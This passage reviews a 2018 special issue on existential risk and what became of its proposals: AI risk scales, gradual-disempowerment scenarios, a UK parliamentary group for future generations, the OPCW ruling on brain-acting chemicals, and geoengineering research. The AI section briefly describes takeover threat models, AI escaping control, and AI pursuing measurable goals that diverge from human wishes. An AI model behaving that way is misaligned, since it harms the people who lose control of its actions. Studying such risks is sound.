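In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger knew of no purple risks. They wrote that AI would become one if people could be sure that strong AI, their term for general AI, would appear within the next hundred years and "would probably be negative". This fits poorly with the rest of the scale, where purple is only for a catastrophe that has begun or could begin at any moment, because something certain to happen by 2118 might still be ninety years away.

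The arrival part of the condition is much closer to being met in late 2026. Forecasters still disagree about when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work, but now mostly about whether it will take years or decades. Arrival is still not completely certain, because a major war, a lasting international ban or an unexpected technical barrier could prevent it.

Researchers still disagree about whether general AI would probably be harmful. Some expect current methods of control to fail once systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Others expect developers to find and correct problems as capabilities grow. Faster progress gives developers less time to do this, but it does not show which group is right.

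Turchin and Denkenberger's own figures did not imply that harm was probable. If the chance of an AI catastrophe during the century was 10 percent, the top of their range, and the chance of general AI arriving was 50 percent, then the chance of catastrophe if it arrived would be 20 percent. For catastrophe to be more likely than not if general AI arrived, the chance of arrival would have to be below 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their concern about the 2030s. A 20 percent chance of losing all life on Earth would justify an enormous effort at prevention, but it does not meet their condition for purple.

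### Catastrophe without superintelligence

Liu and colleagues avoided much of this argument about dates because they did not think an AI catastrophe required superintelligence. Their examples involved surveillance, nuclear deterrence and international cooperation. In their formula, AI could increase humanity's vulnerability as well as being a hazard.

Each example needs further steps before it becomes an existential risk. Automated surveillance could help a repressive government find its opponents before they organised, but the damage would be existential only if such governments controlled most of the world and stayed in power more or less permanently. Deterrence depends on each country believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI made hidden submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, a government might decide to fire first in a crisis. The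 result could be a global catastrophe within days, although some people would probably survive it. Weaker cooperation is the least direct of the three, since it mainly leaves countries less able to deal with other dangers, such as a pandemic.

Later writers developed the idea of a gradual AI catastrophe in more detail. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic institutions until another shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. This closely resembles Liu and colleagues' argument that a modest hazard can be enough if society is already vulnerable.

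Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies currently need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AI takes over most of that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs. The changes could also reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. Humanity might permanently lose control of its future without a war, a collapse or a single moment of takeover.

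This scenario supports Liu and colleagues only in part. It is gradual and does not require a superintelligence that seizes power, but it does require AI that can replace people across most of the economy, which the specialised systems of 2018 could not do. Nobody has to die in this scenario, so it counts as existential only under the part of the definition that concerns humanity's potential.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker if people notice a gradual loss of power and act to stop it, for example by taxing the owners of AI, reserving certain decisions for humans or slowing down its use. It is strongest where competition discourages such steps, because a country or company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. How serious the risk is therefore depends a good deal on whether governments can agree on common limits, so Liu and colleagues' concern about cooperation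 applies here too.

Liu and colleagues published six years before Kasirzadeh and seven before Kulveit and colleagues, but the similarity of their ideas is not evidence that the earlier paper influenced the later ones. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* was another early source for AI safety researchers. It described people slowly losing control as AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure but did not match what people wanted.

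The gradual view gives researchers who study present harms some common ground with those who study future ones. For example, limits on automated surveillance would protect people now and might also make permanent repression less likely. But many present harms have no plausible connection with extinction. The Dutch families deserved protection from a bad algorithm whether or not it raised the risk of a global catastrophe.

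## The practical proposals and what became of them

The editors wanted researchers to work on preventing catastrophes as well as studying them, and some contributors proposed specific steps. Jones and colleagues wanted a group in the British Parliament, and Crowley and colleagues wanted action from the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Currie and Halstead both wrote about geoengineering research, but their advice was more tentative, so it is harder to say whether anyone has followed it.

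### A voice in Parliament for people not yet born

Jones and colleagues compared six institutions that might correct a problem of incentives. A country that acts to prevent a global catastrophe pays for it alone, while people everywhere share the benefits, and many of those people do not exist yet and cannot vote.

| Place | Dates, as of 2018 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993 onwards | Research, advice and education |
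| Israel | 2001–2006 | Advice, proposing laws and vetoing them |
| Scotland | 2005 onwards | Research, advice and education |
| Hungary | 2008–2012 | Investigating complaints and enforcing the law |
| Singapore | 2009 onwards | Research, advice and education |
| Wales | 2016 onwards | Advice that public bodies must normally follow |

The institutions in Israel and Hungary had the most power, and neither kept it for much more than five years. Hungary's commissioner investigated environmental complaints, took more than 200 substantive cases a year and could demand an end to damaging activity, with police backing. A new government then merged the post with three others and cut its budget. Finland's committee, made up of 17 members of parliament from all the parties, cannot block anything, but governments have tended to accept its recommendations.

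Jones and colleagues concluded that a British institution should start with research and advice. They admitted that a body strong enough to protect future generations might be politically impossible, while one that politicians would tolerate might achieve little.

Six cases are not many, and some of the paper's own evidence points the other way. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise, but the government still abolished it in 2010. Politicians in Wales concluded from this that a body not established by legislation is fragile, so they created their commissioner by law. The post has lasted, and its second holder took office in 2023. Legal protection may therefore matter as much to a body's survival as modest powers.

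An all-party parliamentary group is an informal group of members of both Houses who share an interest. Parliament registers it but does not fund it, and it has no power or legal protection. Jones and colleagues saw such a group as a first step towards a joint committee of both Houses that would check every government bill for its effects on future generations. They also wanted ministers to describe the long-term risks of each bill in its explanatory notes, and research institutes to form an expert panel to advise the government.

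Cambridge students set up the group in October 2017. In April 2018 FDSD, a British organisation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, reported that the group had emerged "in large part" from the paper. Students and volunteers ran it until March 2019, when it had 23 members and could afford paid staff. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, counted 108 members by June 2021. They put the group's costs over the previous thirteen months at £63,500. Two funds that also support research on existential risk provided the money.

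The group's most substantial claim is that it secured a House of Lords committee on risk. Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat, wrote in *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020) that the group did this by working with Martin Rees and sixteen other members. The Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2020) confirms that Rees proposed the committee. It started work in October 2020, and in December 2021 it called Britain's system for managing risk "deficient and too inflexible", Research Professional News reported.

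This was a real result, but the Lords might have chosen the subject anyway, because Covid-19 had made it hard to ignore. The committee was also a temporary inquiry into disasters, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted a permanent guardian of future generations. Rees had co-founded CSER and co-written the paper with Avin and colleagues, so he was not an outsider persuaded by the special issue.

Brian and Hilton also claimed some credit when the government promised in March 2021 to review how it assesses risks. The group's staff had published a paper calling for changes, and the deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing. Brian and Hilton put the group's "counterfactual impact" at 67 percent, which allows a fair chance that the government would have acted without it. They put it at 95 percent in Scotland, where the governing party had promised a law on the long-term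 effects of policy. The Scottish government also planned to appoint a future generations commissioner.

Sam Hilton returned to these claims in a December 2025 retrospective. He wrote that the British government had by then made "incremental, although not transformative" changes to how it handles extreme risks. Scotland still had no commissioner, and he thought it somewhat unlikely to get one. Hilton's willingness to mark down his own work makes his account more credible. The account also shows that a government's promise is a poor measure of success.

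A bill from Lord Bird, the group's co-chair and the founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, came closer to changing the law. It would have required public bodies to publish assessments of how their decisions would affect future generations. It would also have created a national commission and the joint parliamentary committee that Jones and colleagues had recommended. According to UK Parliament's record of the bill (2022), it passed the Lords and reached the Commons in February 2022. It went no further before the session ended. Bird introduced it again that July, and that version lapsed too. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and ministers had said in 2020 that they could not support an earlier draft. The group helped draft the bill and campaign for it, but the bill was modelled mainly on the Welsh law, which was older than the paper.

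The group also spent years on an inquiry into long-term policy-making. It took evidence from former heads of the civil service and from the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton, among others, but as of December 2025 it had not published the report.

By 2023 the secretariat consisted of one person, Caroline Baylon. She had to stop work in early 2024 because of a family emergency, and there was no money to hire a replacement. The group lost its registration that March, but it registered again and was holding events from November 2025. Jones and colleagues had worried that politicians would abolish a body with too much power, but their own group, which had almost none, lapsed for more than a year because it depended on one person.

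The group is the clearest example of anyone acting on a paper in the special issue. The paper also recommended a legal duty for ministers to describe the long-term risks of their bills, and a joint committee, but neither exists. Jones and colleagues had also hoped to write the rights of future generations into a proposed British Bill of Rights, but the government dropped that bill in 2023.

### Chemicals that act on the brain

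The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but allows them for some purposes, such as "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Governments wrote that exception with tear gas in mind. Tear gas irritates the eyes and airways, but its effects soon pass. Some other chemicals act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious. Russian forces used such chemicals to end a siege at a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died.

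Crowley and colleagues worried that if governments treated these chemicals as another kind of tear gas, a state could develop them for its police and end up with a weapon its army could use. Advances in neuroscience might also make new ones possible, which would give more governments an interest in the exception and make the rules harder to defend. Crowley and colleagues wanted the convention's members to address the problem at their review conference in November 2018.

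The conference ended without an agreed final document, mainly because members disagreed about chemical attacks in Syria. Review conferences work by consensus, so a few governments can block any agreement. Supporters of a restriction kept pursuing it in the ordinary meetings of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where members can vote.

They succeeded on 1 December 2021. In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the member states declared that using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The member states relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the margin between an incapacitating dose and a harmful one can be very small. An aerosol spreads unevenly and people react to it differently, so nobody can give a whole crowd a safe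 dose. The member states also asked the advisers to keep the science under review.

A United States government report republished by Iran Watch gives the vote as 85 to 10, so fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members voted in favour. The report also says the American effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

Both countries objected to the text. Iran's delegation to the OPCW had complained in March 2021 of "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the organisation that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that about 10,000 such substances existed, with uses in farming, medicine and other fields.

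The number is less of a problem than it sounds, because the members restricted only one use of the chemicals, which did not affect farmers or doctors. Shulgin's objection about vagueness is stronger, because the members published no list and governments could disagree about whether a new substance acts mainly on the brain. But a state could have avoided a list by developing a substance that was not on it.

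The decision also covers only aerosols, and it interprets the convention without amending it, so governments that voted against it may keep reading the exception differently. Even so, the decision makes it much harder for a police force to claim that the convention allows a gas like the one used in Moscow. The next review conference, in May 2023, again ended without an agreed document.

Crowley and colleagues got much of what they wanted, but three years later than they had sought and at a different meeting. There is no evidence that their paper in *Futures* helped. According to the Swiss government's announcement (2021), Australia, the United States and Switzerland initiated the decision after years of Swiss work on the subject. Crowley had also been publishing on the problem since 2009. If campaigners influenced the outcome, it was probably through that longer effort rather than one article.

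### Whether to study dimming the sun

SPICE was a British research project on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its engineers planned to test a delivery system by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water would not have affected the climate, but environmental groups objected to the test as a step towards using the technology. A patent application by people connected with the project also raised concern. The researchers called off the test in 2012.

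Currie was concerned about the incentives that rules for such research create. Scientists build careers on publications and new results, and usually get little credit for consulting the public or thinking about international politics. If governance simply adds work and delay, able researchers may choose another subject, and those who remain may be the ones least interested in the social questions. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted his conclusion that societies need to re-evaluate "the role of the 'scientist' itself". This describes the difficulty fairly, but gives a funding agency little guidance on which rules to adopt.

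Halstead asked whether research on reflecting sunlight would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely, a question that comes before how to govern it. In the research's favour, warming of more than 6°C would be far outside anything humans have experienced, and reflecting sunlight might be the only way to stop it quickly. But countries could fight over who controlled the temperature, and the prospect of a technical remedy might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Halstead thought both sides had a plausible case and saw no clear way to weigh them, a situation the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls "complex cluelessness".

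He still favoured some research because he thought the largest unknowns were political, and researchers can study those without developing the technology. But even research on treaties and security may make the idea seem more normal, so some of the uncertainty remains.

Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp took up the same problem in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), and worried more than Halstead had about the jump in temperature if the injections suddenly stopped. Halstead thought people overstated this danger, and governments would indeed have good reason to restart the injections after an ordinary interruption. Tang and Kemp were concerned about a nuclear war or similar disaster that left nobody able to restart them, so that the survivors would face rapid warming as well. They thought small, well-coordinated use of the technology would carry little risk, but relying heavily on it would be imprudent.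 Kemp worked at CSER, so the paper partly continued the discussion inside the centre.

Public money for the research has since grown. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate, five of which might include small outdoor experiments. The agency required the researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor test. Those conditions address some of what went wrong with SPICE. The programme includes work on ethics and governance, but paying for outdoor experiments goes well beyond the cautious start that Halstead recommended.

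Outdoor research has met setbacks elsewhere. Harvard University gave up a long-planned balloon experiment in March 2024, and Florida banned geoengineering altogether in 2025. Meanwhile, Stardust, a company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million from private investors in October 2025. Currie wanted people to consider this sort of effect, because if public research becomes too difficult, more of the work may move to companies that have less reason to publish their results. None of these decisions has a known connection with either paper.

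### Responsibility, advice and volcanoes

The editors compared Husbands's view of dual-use research to the duty to avoid plagiarism. Her approach makes scientists, in her words, "part of the solution", although a professional norm will not stop somebody who intends harm. Craig used the British government's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident to explain how officials deal with extreme risks, and stressed that wording strongly affects whether ministers and the public understand the advice.

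Denkenberger and Blair examined ways to delay or weaken a supervolcanic eruption, such as adding weight to the ground above the magma. Nobody has tried this on a supervolcano, and a mistake could be disastrous.

The United States government has taken a broader interest in catastrophe. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The law requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to assess these risks every ten years and to plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. RAND, an American research organisation, published the first assessment in October 2024. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

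There is no known link between the law and the special issue. Most of the dangers on RAND's list are the sudden events that the editors thought researchers already studied well. But the duty to plan for survival applies whatever the cause, which fits Avin and colleagues' case for remedies that work against several dangers.
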